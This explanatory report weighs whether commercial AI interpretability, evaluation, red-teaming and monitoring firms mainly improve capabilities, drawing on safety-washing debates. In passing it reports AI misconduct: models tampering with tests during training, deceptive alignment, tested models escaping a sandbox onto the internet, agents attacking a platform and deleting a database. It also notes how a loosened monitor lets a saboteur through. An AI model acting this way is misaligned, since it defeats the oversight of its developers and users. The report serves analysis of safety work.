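# Do Commercial Interpretability and Evaluation Products Mainly Improve AI Capabilities?

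## What safety companies sell and what capability spillover means

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or because a system pursues goals its developers never intended. Universities, charities and AI developers have done most of this work, but since about 2023 some start-ups have tried to make a business of it. They sell software and services for inspecting the inner workings of AI models, changing how they behave, testing them for dangerous abilities or monitoring them in use. The term "safety company" covers any company whose stated purpose includes reducing AI risk, whatever its legal form.

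Much of what helps a customer control a model also makes the model a better product. If a bank learns why its chatbot misreads contracts, it will want to fix the problem, and the repaired chatbot is worth more. This side effect is called capability spillover, meaning a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply developers can build or run them, that results from work presented as safety work. Some critics go further and accuse the companies of safety-washing, which means presenting work or an organisation as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes little or mainly serves other ends. Defenders answer that customers bring money, data and difficult real cases, which improve the tools faster than grants alone would. Who is right depends largely on what the tools do to a model.

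### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs text through the network. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

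Those habits come from post-training. The developer usually starts with examples of good answers and then turns to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt with a number, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or an ordinary program. An RL environment is a task with an automatic scorer. For example, the task might be to repair broken software, with the model earning a point if its repair passes every test in a hidden set. Models sometimes learn to get high scores without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests, and customers buy safety tools partly to catch this.

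### Tools that work on the inside of a model

People don't write a model's weights by hand, so they can't read them the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, not just what it outputs. Researchers examine the model's internal activity, which is the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as one that appears whenever the text concerns drug doses.

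Single numbers in the list rarely match single concepts, because the network packs in more concepts than it has numbers and lets them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites the activity *x* at one point in the model as a weighted sum of many candidate patterns *d*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant and each strength *f* is zero or positive. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, so it learns to describe each piece of text with only a few active patterns. For a sentence about aspirin, one active pattern might correspond to medicines and another to quantities. A person or another model then labels each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction always loses some information and the labels are guesses, so a researcher who finds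 a pattern labelled "deception" still has to check that the label is accurate.

A probe starts with a concept that someone already cares about, such as truth. The researcher feeds the model a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, records the model's internal activity for each, and fits a small classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from that activity. If the classifier also works on new statements, the model's activity carries information about truth. The probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer.

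Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. In the simplest form, the operator multiplies a pattern *d* by a strength α and adds the result to the activity *x*, giving *x* + α*d*. For example, adding a pattern for formal language makes the model write a stiff email instead of a chatty one. If α is too large, the output becomes nonsense. Steering is quick to try and undo because it leaves the weights unchanged.

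### Tools that work from the outside

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a copy of a company network with a known flaw and record whether it breaks in. In red-teaming, a kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. An evaluation and an RL environment can use the same materials, even the same scoring program, but an evaluation uses the score to report on the model, while an RL environment uses it to train the model.

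Monitoring means watching a deployed model's actions or internal activity for unwanted behaviour. It matters most for agents, which are models that do things such as run code or send messages with little human involvement. A monitor might halt a coding agent that is about to delete a customer database without permission.

### Who sells what

Goodfire sells tools for examining and changing the inner workings of models. Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and others founded the San Francisco company in June 2024. Goodfire's *About Us* describes it as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. Its first product pitch focused on debugging and steering models. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, likened the controls to brain surgery on the model and said they could reduce the need for expensive retraining.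 Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (SVDaily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised customers that its platform, Ember, would let them both shape a model's behaviour precisely and improve its performance.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement of the round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, put more weight on training. Goodfire calls using interpretability tools to control what a model learns during training "intentional design". The announcement also described a second line of business, extracting scientific knowledge from models in biology and medicine.

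OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* traced the talks to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how their own models had caused security breaches. The talks ended without a deal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report of 17 November 2026, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Goodfire will instead place researchers inside OpenAI to watch for unexpected behaviour during training. The same report put Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire at $1 million, so the investment matters more as an endorsement than as funding. No funding round has updated Goodfire's February valuation.

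Irregular and Gray Swan are private, venture-backed companies that sell tests. Both describe their business as security, which overlaps with safety when the attacker might be a misused model or the model itself. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Israel in 2023, under the name Pattern Labs according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Irregular runs models through simulated attacks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. CTech reported that its tests have included getting past antivirus software and carrying out hacking operations without human help. Between July and September 2026, several customers disclosed that their models had got out of Irregular's test environment and onto the internet, and Irregular accepted part of the blame for a faulty configuration.

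Investors seem not to have minded. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported on 23 September 2026 that the company was raising money at that valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, and that the terms could still change. Irregular's last completed funding on record is therefore the $80 million it announced in September 2025. Nevo also told Globes that the company now helps the leading developers train their models to be safer, which goes beyond testing.

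Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded Gray Swan in 2023, building on their research at Carnegie Mellon University into how AI systems fail under attack. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, published in Forbes's Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, reports that about 15,000 outside testers compete on the company's Arena platform to break models before release, for instance by getting them to reveal medical records or print the complete lyrics of "Hotel California". The article also reports that Gray Swan uses records of these attacks to train Shade, an agent that continuously attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful answers or forbidden tools. The company announced a $40 million funding round in May 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026), which valued it at $200 million according to Forbes BiH.

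Apollo Research sells monitoring, but it started in May 2023 as a charitably funded evaluation group. Apollo Research (2024) described its subject as the risk from deceptively aligned systems, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims while working towards others. The group became a public benefit corporation on 20 January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first investment round of undisclosed size, led by the venture firm 50Y, and reserved one of its three board seats for a director who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

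Its product, Watcher, works in stages, as iXBT's *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026) describes. A first check screens each action the agent takes for problems such as data theft or deletion without permission. Anything suspicious goes to a more powerful model for closer analysis, and a person then approves or rejects the action. Goodfire's monitors also read the model's internal states, so the product types partly overlap. A company can also use neither and run its agents' activity logs through conventional security software.

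### What counts as a capability gain

The word "capability" covers three different effects. A model can do something new, such as finding a kind of software flaw it could never find before. It can also do the same things more reliably, or do them while costing less to build or run. Deng was referring to this last effect when discussing the saving on retraining.

The effects differ in how directly they bear on risk, but gains in reliability or efficiency can soon lead to gains in capability. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, and one mistake at any step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent finishes about 37% of its jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. The agent can't do any individual step that it couldn't do before, but a customer would say it can now do the job. Savings can also increase capabilities, because a developer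 who spends less on one training run can put the savings toward a larger one.

Absolute spillover is any capability gain from safety work, while differential spillover is the capability gained relative to the safety gained. Suppose one tool adds two points to a model's score on a coding test and lets the developer catch most attempts at sabotage, while another adds one point and catches none. The first has larger absolute spillover but much smaller differential spillover. People who think any acceleration of AI is dangerous will object to both tools, but those who think what matters is having protections ready before dangerous abilities arrive will want the first one built.

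Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, holds the latter view. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he says such a product must "directly and differentially speed up AGI safety". By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means systems that can carry out long safety research projects by themselves. His requirement is sensible but hard to check. Test scores can roughly measure capability within days of a change, but safety has no comparable measure, and much of the claimed benefit concerns models that do not exist yet. A fair estimate would also subtract any gain the customer could have made through ordinary engineering.

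Fewer false statements by a chatbot, the kind of improvement Goodfire reports from one of its own experiments, show how one change can land on either side of the ledger. Imagine a chatbot that faces 1,000 factual questions. It answers 700 correctly and 200 falsely, and on the remaining 100 it admits that it does not know. Two different repairs could each cut the false answers by half:

| | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
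|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Repair A | 700 | 100 | 200 |
| Repair B | 800 | 100 | 100 |

Repair A stops the chatbot from bluffing on 100 questions but doesn't increase the number it answers correctly. Its score therefore stays the same on a test that counts only correct answers, but clearly rises on one that subtracts points for errors. A hospital that pays staff to check every answer also sees a clear gain, because the share of attempted answers that are correct rises from 78% to 88%. Repair B raises the score on both kinds of test. Both repairs halve the number of false statements, so a safety researcher can claim either as progress on honesty, and a sales team can advertise either as a better chatbot.

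The safety claim is stronger if the method does more than reduce the number of wrong answers. A technique that finds internal signs that a statement lacks support might one day help expose a model that deceives on purpose. That depends on how well lessons from today's commercial problems transfer to dangerous failures of more capable systems, which a count of wrong answers doesn't measure.

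## The case that these products mainly serve performance

Most critics of safety companies accept that the tools work. They object that the tools give customers better models and speed up AI development, but improve safety too little to justify the "safety" label. People first made this accusation against AI developers, before most of the safety companies existed.

### Where the accusation came from

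The word "safetywashing" caught on through LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk publish. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. His example of greenwashing was Chevron, an oil company that owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and, by one account, spends little on the butterflies and many millions of dollars on advertising them. His AI example was a new company that wanted its models to operate all software with a programming interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he had read only the company's website. He may not have coined the term, since one commenter remembered hearing it from AI ethics researchers in 2018.

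Safety-washing can happen without anyone lying. Scholl also discussed the signs that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels. He thought the signs probably help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up care about it. But he suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if water cost less. Similarly, as AI safety gets more money and attention, more people gain from describing their work as safety work. A founder who can truthfully call a product either "debugging software" or "AI safety infrastructure" will tend to choose the description that attracts better recruits.

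The people who care most about safety may be the most at risk of being fooled by claims about it. A commenter, MathiasKB, told Scholl that he had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament because it looked like a contribution to safety. He had only a strained account of how the work would make AI safer, and he found that most people he met in the field were making similar mistakes. Scholl replied that such errors can be actively harmful in AI, because people whose employers' leaders talk about safety conclude that building more capable systems must help it. Another commenter, jimrandomh, doubted that the claims would fool a smart person who looked closely. He expected them to persuade politicians and the public, who rarely look closely, and to ease the consciences of researchers who build more capable AI.

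In *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vaintrob (2023) described companies that choose whichever idea of safety suits them, or that use the word "safety" for other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias. She warned that this confuses people and weakens the incentive to do better, since a company that already has the public's approval gains little by making expensive changes.

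AI is especially vulnerable to the problem because safety researchers and AI developers belong to the same social circle. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace staff attend the same parties. Without an agreed measure of safety, outsiders also struggle to expose a false safety claim, and critics can easily accuse anyone whose approach they dislike of making one.

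Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later applied the term, in *Safetywashing*, to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. *How the AI safety community can counter safety-washing* also extended it to governments, on the grounds that AI safety is influential enough to get lip service at summits but not action.

### How the argument works

In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, a careers adviser for people entering AI safety argued that customers usually don't care whether a purchase improves the world, because they want their own lives to get better immediately. Charities also face pressure to please their funders, but the adviser thought this distorted their work less, since those funders usually want to improve the world. A bank that buys a tool to stop its chatbot misreading contracts would presumably buy the same tool from a seller with no interest in AI risk.

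Critics also argue that finding a flaw in a model is a large part of improving it. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* lists identifying failure modes and understanding a model's limitations among the benefits of Ember, its platform for steering models. Any product team would want these benefits, and the bank's engineers can use what they find without thinking about deception or loss of control.

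Competition pushes companies to favor features that improve performance. A company might have ten engineers and two features, one that reduces factual errors and one that looks for signs of deliberate deception. If forty customers renew their contracts because of the error feature and only two because of the deception feature, it is sensible for a manager to move three engineers to error reduction, and refusing could lose customers to a rival. After several such decisions, the deception feature would have one part-time engineer, although nobody decided to abandon it.

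Lysander Mawby, who is building a safety start-up, and Josh Landes, who works at the training organisation BlueDot, want more such companies. But in *AI safety needs startups* (2026) they concede that many companies with a strong safety thesis will drift into pure capabilities work or into faster-growing markets. They add that drift can be healthy if the original idea was bad.

The company keeps its safety label as its product changes. The label can help it attract investors, hire engineers who would never join an ordinary software company, and soften criticism from people who worry about AI. Critics see the change of product as a loss for safety because an engineer who spends three years making chatbots more accurate might otherwise have spent them at a charity, learning to detect deception in AI systems.

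No one in this story is dishonest and no product is useless, which makes it hard to rebut by pointing to the founders' sincerity or to satisfied customers. But it rests on four empirical claims, and evidence could refute any of them:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Customers pay for better performance | Customers spend heavily on tools that leave performance unchanged or reduce it, such as a monitor that slows an agent down |
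| Finding flaws shows how to improve the model | Customers who use the tool improve their models no faster than similar customers who use ordinary debugging |
| Competition favours the most profitable use | Companies keep staff on unprofitable safety features through several years of growth |
| The label diverts people and money from better safety work | Most of the recruits and investors would otherwise have gone to ordinary AI companies |

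The claim about diverted people and money is the hardest to check because it depends on where they would otherwise have gone. If a venture fund backed a company labeled as safety but would otherwise have backed another AI coding tool, its investment took no money from safety research. The defenders' case depends on the same unknown, and Mawby and Landes explicitly assume that safety companies bring new people into the field rather than just hiring them away from charities.

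There is also some reason to doubt the claim about competition. Andon Labs advises founders of safety start-ups to charge more, partly because the field has so few competitors that a customer who walks away has no alternative. A company without rivals can afford to keep a feature that few people buy, though its investors may still object.

Even if all four claims are true, whether these products mainly serve performance depends on what is measured. A company could earn nine-tenths of its revenue from ordinary debugging and use the remaining tenth to build the world's best deception detector. Its products would mainly serve performance by revenue, but perhaps mainly serve safety by their effect on risk. Critics who care about risk have to show that the products' effects mainly favor performance, which they can't do with sales figures alone.

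### Do safety-minded founders make things worse?

In 2025, one of the people behind Coordinal Research, a group that works on automating safety research, posted *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* on LessWrong to ask for help with that question. News about Mechanize, a start-up with ties to the research institute Epoch, prompted the post. The poster had gone back and forth for three years over whether to start a company, and had heard objections to every idea. Critics asked people who build evaluation companies, "Isn't that just doing the homework for the labs?" They said that automating research was just capabilities work, and they told people who work on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, that developers would eventually solve the problem anyway.

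The homework complaint is that outside testing subsidizes developers and can give false reassurance. A developer has to test a new model anyway, so an outside firm that does it well saves the developer effort and tells it what to fix. The developer can then cite the outside test as evidence of its own care, even if nobody has a test that would reveal the dangers of a far more capable system. The subsidy is clearest when the tester works for free. A developer that pays a commercial firm the full cost gets no subsidy, although it may still get a better test than its own staff could have run. Payment doesn't remove the worry about false reassurance, and might make it worse.

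The poster suggested that safety-minded people give up on start-up ideas too easily. In the harshest comment, someone replied that many such people had already founded companies and that, as far as the commenter could tell, "every single one of those companies has been net negative". The commenter thought the field already had too many start-ups, and that when someone believes their start-up idea is beneficial, it is typically harmful.

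The commenter soon withdrew the broad claim and argued instead that every company building the most capable general-purpose models had been net negative, while narrow companies with almost no chance of accelerating artificial general intelligence were probably net positive. Another participant then praised Gray Swan and a similar company, Haize Labs, for their work against jailbreaks.

This correction matters because people could easily quote the original line against the companies in this report. Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo don't build frontier models, so the revised charge doesn't cover them. But it doesn't clear them either, because a company that helps OpenAI or Anthropic train or test models can't easily claim that it has almost no chance of speeding those labs up. Neither version of the comment included a case-by-case account of the harm, so it is better evidence of what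 some people in the field believed than of what the companies had done.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, took a gentler view in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*. He thought almost all start-ups are good for the world, except for a small set that bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. But he worried that safety-minded founders are unusually likely to start companies of that kind. They expected powerful AI before most investors did, which gives them an advantage over other founders in that area, and a founder who wants to make money will use it.

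Others in the discussion were positive about the tool companies. One considered interpretability, evaluation and security firms beneficial, citing Goodfire and Gray Swan as examples. Another thought anything that improves interpretability was obviously worthwhile, provided the improvement is real and not just perceived.

### The critics turn to Apollo and Goodfire

By March 2026 the criticism had become more specific. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, attacked Apollo, the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. He argued that these evaluators use charitable and public money to help AI developers with testing for free, and get almost nothing in return. He knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. He also argued that the arrangement gives developers good publicity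 and reverses the burden of proof, since outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous. He thinks developers should have to show that their research won't kill everyone.

Much of this has little to do with commerce, because METR and the UK institute don't sell products. The description was also going out of date for Apollo, which had become a for-profit company two months earlier. The claim about reassurance, that an outside test can make a developer look careful without constraining it, does apply to companies like Irregular.

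Commenters disputed the claim that the tests have no consequences. One cited the European Union's AI Act and AI statutes in California, New York and Texas, and said that evaluators' work had often helped to get such laws passed. That is a real benefit if true, but the critic was looking for laws that require independent audits and force a developer to act on worrying results, and the commenter didn't show that these laws do both.

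Goodfire came up because two of Apollo's cofounders had left to join it. The ControlAI adviser called it "a startup leveraging interpretability for capabilities". The same commenter thought this described part of Goodfire's work, and wished it did less of it, but said the phrase would mislead someone who didn't know the company. They also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The adviser disregards stated motives, and so reads "we build capabilities for good reasons" as "we build capabilities". The commenter wanted people to examine Goodfire's research, and thought a company could be justified in building better systems if they were also safer than what others would have built.

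The adviser is right that good motives don't change what a tool does. But his method also leaves out the most important claim, that the same work makes a model safer. That claim is about effects, and only the research can test it. In its February 2026 announcement, Goodfire emphasized controlling what models learn in training. This supports the adviser's description of the company's direction but doesn't show how the benefits divide between safety and capabilities. A separate objection is that training on interpretability signals could teach a model to hide what those signals reveal. This objection would apply even if Goodfire added nothing to capabilities.

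One reader of *AI safety needs startups* commented that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse, and that any new one should have to meet a very high standard. Someone replying conceded that the strongest example is Anthropic, which began as an explicit safety company and now pushes the frontier forward, but added that Anthropic has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that there were too few other cases to establish a pattern. That seems right, at least for tool sellers. Anthropic builds frontier models, which exposes it to pressures that a monitoring company doesn't face, and most of the tool companies are less than four years old.

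### Useful products with a misleading label

Some critics object only that a company's safety label exaggerates its contribution to safety. This is much easier to prove, because they can accept that the company does no harm, or even some good. Scholl's example is the towel signs in hotels, which save some water but also make the hotel look better than it deserves. Habryka similarly said that it is fairly easy for a start-up to be good for the world and much harder for one to be substantially good for safety. He saw no reason to expect every company to help with AI safety. On that view, a company that repairs chatbots does nothing wrong unless it uses that work to appeal for safety researchers or safety donors' money.

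An exaggerated label is easier to fix than a harmful product, because the company only has to describe its work more precisely. In a comment on Scholl's post, Andrew Critch suggested that people say "existential safety" when they mean preventing human extinction, which would make it harder to pass off ordinary quality control as the same thing. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, proposed a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces extinction risk and show that it doesn't merely advance capabilities.

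Another commenter expected researchers to treat the questionnaire as box-ticking. He argued that almost any AI paper can claim some remote connection to extinction risk, so the questionnaire might produce more safety-washing. One of Hendrycks's colleagues answered that a written claim at least gives other people something more definite to attack than a vague claim made to a funder in conversation. The same reasoning could apply to companies. If Goodfire or Apollo wrote down which dangerous failure each product should help prevent, and what result would show that it doesn't, outsiders could check the claim without guessing at anyone's motives.

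### How defenders answer

Defenders reply that reliability is part of safety. An agent that deletes a customer's database because it misunderstood an instruction causes harm, as does a medical chatbot that invents a dose. A tool that prevents these failures makes AI safer in the everyday sense, even if the company that bought it only wanted to avoid refunds.

Some critics see that success as the problem. One reader of *AI safety needs startups* argued that AI's mistakes are an important limit on its use for things like mass surveillance and highly persuasive advertising, so removing them would bring greater dangers closer. Defenders of safety products sometimes also say that AI's flaws hold it back. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares these products to cybersecurity, which helped the internet economy to grow, and warns that AI's acceleration will stall unless someone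 reduces its risks. A person who wants AI to slow down could read that as a reason not to build the products. But this is an argument against making AI dependable at all, and gives no special reason to distrust companies. It applies equally to a charity that publishes a successful safety method for free.

Defenders also argue, correctly, that a performance benefit doesn't rule out a safety benefit. Apollo's Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that in at least some cases the two incentives align well enough to support a business. A monitor that saves its owner money by stopping accidental data leaks may also catch an agent that leaks data on purpose, though we can't tell from the savings how often it would do so. But the serious critics claim only that the safety benefit is small compared with the performance benefit. To answer them, a company would have to test its monitor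 on agents that are trying to evade it, because customers' savings come mostly from catching agents that aren't.

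## The case that selling safety tools makes them better

Defenders of safety companies believe that selling a safety tool makes it better at preventing harm, mainly because customers run it on far more AI activity than a research group could study. Suppose an agent does something seriously dangerous once in a million tasks. A charity that tests 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. A company whose monitor runs on 50 million tasks can expect to see about 50, as long as the monitor detects them.

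Marius Hobbhahn gives the fullest version of this argument in *The case for AGI safety products*, which he published in January 2026 when Apollo became a public benefit corporation. He was defending a decision his company had just made. But he sets conditions that many safety products would not meet, and he says he isn't fully confident in the argument.

### What a safety product has to do

Hobbhahn sets five requirements for a commercial safety product. It must speed up safety work more than it speeds up AI development in general, for example by giving developers' safety teams better tests. Its makers need a clear hypothesis about why it would still help with AGI-level systems. It should make it safer to deploy advanced agents. Improving the product for customers should also improve the safety of frontier AI, and the product has to make a profit.

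The requirement about customers is the hardest to meet. Suppose the customers of a coding monitor complain about false alarms. The engineers might train the monitor to distinguish sabotage from clumsy code, which would help the customers and make the monitor better at catching a dangerous agent. Or they might raise the alarm threshold so that the monitor flags only the most obvious failures. The customers would be just as pleased, but a careful saboteur could get past the monitor more easily.

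Hobbhahn expects five fields to suit such products: evaluations, monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, red-teaming, and computer security. He names Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan as examples, along with the AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards and insurance for AI risks. He also praises Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute built for running evaluations, and Docent, a non-profit's tool for studying what agents do. He says companies could have built both, and he may be right, but they also show that good tools can come from governments and non-profits.

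He would leave theoretical work and most AI governance work to non-profits, because neither has an obvious customer and a company that tried to sell either would soon have to switch to another product.

He compares AI safety to solar power. Universities led the solar field while it lacked scientific insights, and companies took over when the main problems became manufacturing and adoption. He thinks some parts of AI safety have reached the same point, where customers teach researchers at least as much as traditional research does. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the owner of a solar panel can read its output on a meter, while a bank that buys a monitor has no simple way to tell whether it would catch an agent that was deliberately hiding something.

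### How lessons could carry over

Hobbhahn says safety products are an "actively bad idea" if the incentive to make money doesn't line up closely enough with the need to prevent disasters. He thinks the two have moved closer since late 2024, when researchers began to see small versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Ordinary customers now run into such failures too. He gives the example of a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a database.

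Hobbhahn's case depends on two kinds of transfer. The first is transfer over time, meaning that work on today's systems helps with later ones. He expects the first systems that can automate AI research to use the same basic network design as today's, with heavy pretraining and reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but not a new paradigm.

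If he's right, a lot of today's work would remain useful. Software that runs evaluations needs few changes when the model changes. Monitoring should still work even if people can no longer read a model's written reasoning, because agents will probably still act through code and other readable interfaces. Much computer security doesn't depend on the model's design. Interpretability carries over less completely, because engineers have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each new model. They keep the method but lose the labelled features.

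Transfer in problem space means that work on common commercial problems helps with rare dangerous ones. Many companies will pay to stop a model from leaking private information, but very few will pay to find out whether a developer's internal model is scheming. Hobbhahn admits that most commercial and safety problems don't overlap, but he describes two situations in which they do. In one, both problems need the same method. For example, a reliable way to read a model's internal activity would help with both false statements and deception. In the other, the solution to the everyday problem also protects against the dangerous one.

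Access control is his example of the latter, and it's the most convincing one he gives. If an agent can read only one database, the restriction works the same way whether the threat is a hacker, a dishonest employee or a misaligned model, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

A product for everyday commercial problems needs both kinds of transfer. A filter for leaked passwords might work perfectly on every future model and still miss an agent that hides the passwords in an image. Hobbhahn calls the assumption of transfer "load-bearing" and says anyone who rejects it should also reject his conclusion. That includes people who think AGI safety first needs theoretical progress, for instance in agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices. He thinks monitoring is the most promising product, but wrote that nobody had yet verified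 this in practice.

A reader who was considering building safety monitors worried that they would really be tools for making AI reliable enough to sell. The reader suggested asking whether the capabilities team of a company that didn't care about safety could have taken on the same project. Hobbhahn, of Apollo, agreed that monitors would probably make AI more useful to customers, but thought they were unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time on making models more capable.

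The reader wasn't satisfied, because more useful AI also makes it more profitable to develop the underlying models. Hobbhahn's reply covers the direct technical effect but not this financial one. The reader also saw a large possible benefit in collecting reproducible examples of misbehaviour from real work, which safety researchers badly need. But those examples may contain a customer's private code, so the company might be able to see them but not share them.

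### Who would build the tools otherwise

If AI takes over a growing share of the economy, the people who oversee it will need ways to keep it safe. Hobbhahn compares this demand to spending on computer security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the IT market, without giving a source. Demand could be much lower if AI turns out to be easy to control, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding back its use. He argues that the most influential organisations in almost any field have been companies and governments, and rarely non-profits. The leading safety organisations will therefore probably be companies, he argues, and he wants people who care about extreme risks to run them.

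Goodfire's Eric Ho made a similar forecast before he had a product to sell. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, he guessed that risk and compliance would account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending. He had just left RippleMatch, the recruiting company he co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risk. His list of possible businesses included testing, red-teaming, monitoring and interpretability software. He thought the interpretability software could speed up research and also sell to companies that had to explain their models' decisions, perhaps because a regulator required it. He expected customers to monitor mostly mundane things.

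Even if the market does become large, Hobbhahn thinks good tools would come too late if safety-minded people left it to ordinary entrepreneurs and spent their own time on problems with no customers. Someone has to create the market, he says, and the people who understand the risks best mostly work at non-profits or AI developers. *AI safety needs startups*, by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, supports him with the example of the payments company Stripe. Developers could process card payments online for years before Stripe made it easy in 2010. Mawby and Landes argue that a delay of even six months could matter for a safety product.

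But this argument limits the earlier one about learning from customers. Hobbhahn says founders must prepare for some dangers before they have any feedback, because the first example could be a catastrophe. For those dangers, the founder's theory of what could go wrong has to guide the product, and customers can't correct the theory.

### Money for large-scale safety work

Hobbhahn expects AI systems to do much of the work of designing tests, attacking models and reviewing agents' actions, which would let safety researchers make progress by buying more computing power. He thought someone could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He would like donors to pay for this, but guesses that venture investors move faster. Apollo Research gave similar reasons for changing its legal form, saying that it would struggle to meet demand as a non-profit.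 It still expects donors to help fund its governance work and some of its research.

Venture investors put far more money into AI than grantmakers put into AI safety. Mawby and Landes estimate venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They note that one AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, an amount comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. A defender of their essay cited estimates that the world spends about 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on AI safety.

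Charitable funding can also disappear suddenly. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. A company with many customers and several investors is less exposed to the failure of any one of them.

Charitable money may soon be much less scarce. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic, which also invested in Apollo, plans to donate $100 million in a year. Anthropic has since gone public, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of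 their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. But a founder who turned to venture capital in 2024 because there were few donors might choose differently now.

Investors' money also helps safety only if the company spends it on safety. A start-up that raises $100 million and spends $90 million on sales and ordinary product features has $10 million left for safety.

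### A place in the supply chain

Mawby and Landes compare using an AI product to paying by card. The payment passes through the shop's card reader, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, each of which can stop fraud. Similarly, a request to an AI application may pass through filters and monitoring software before it reaches the developer's model. A company that sells one of these layers can catch failures there and learn about them early, whereas a charity that studies AI from outside would have to persuade someone to share the information.

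They add that governments can require a protection once companies can buy it. A law requiring every hospital to monitor its AI agents would achieve little if no working monitor was on sale. But such a law could also reward weak products, because hospitals may buy the cheapest monitor that passes inspection.

Their historical examples are mostly large companies that already had a strong position. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, and WhatsApp gave end-to-end encryption to billions of users. These examples show what a business can do once customers depend on it, but not that a young company will reach that position with its safety aims intact.

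A place in the supply chain also gives little protection against failures that happen before a model reaches customers. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund invested in Apollo, concedes in Transformer that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. He wants public investment and international cooperation to address them.

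### When safety pays for itself

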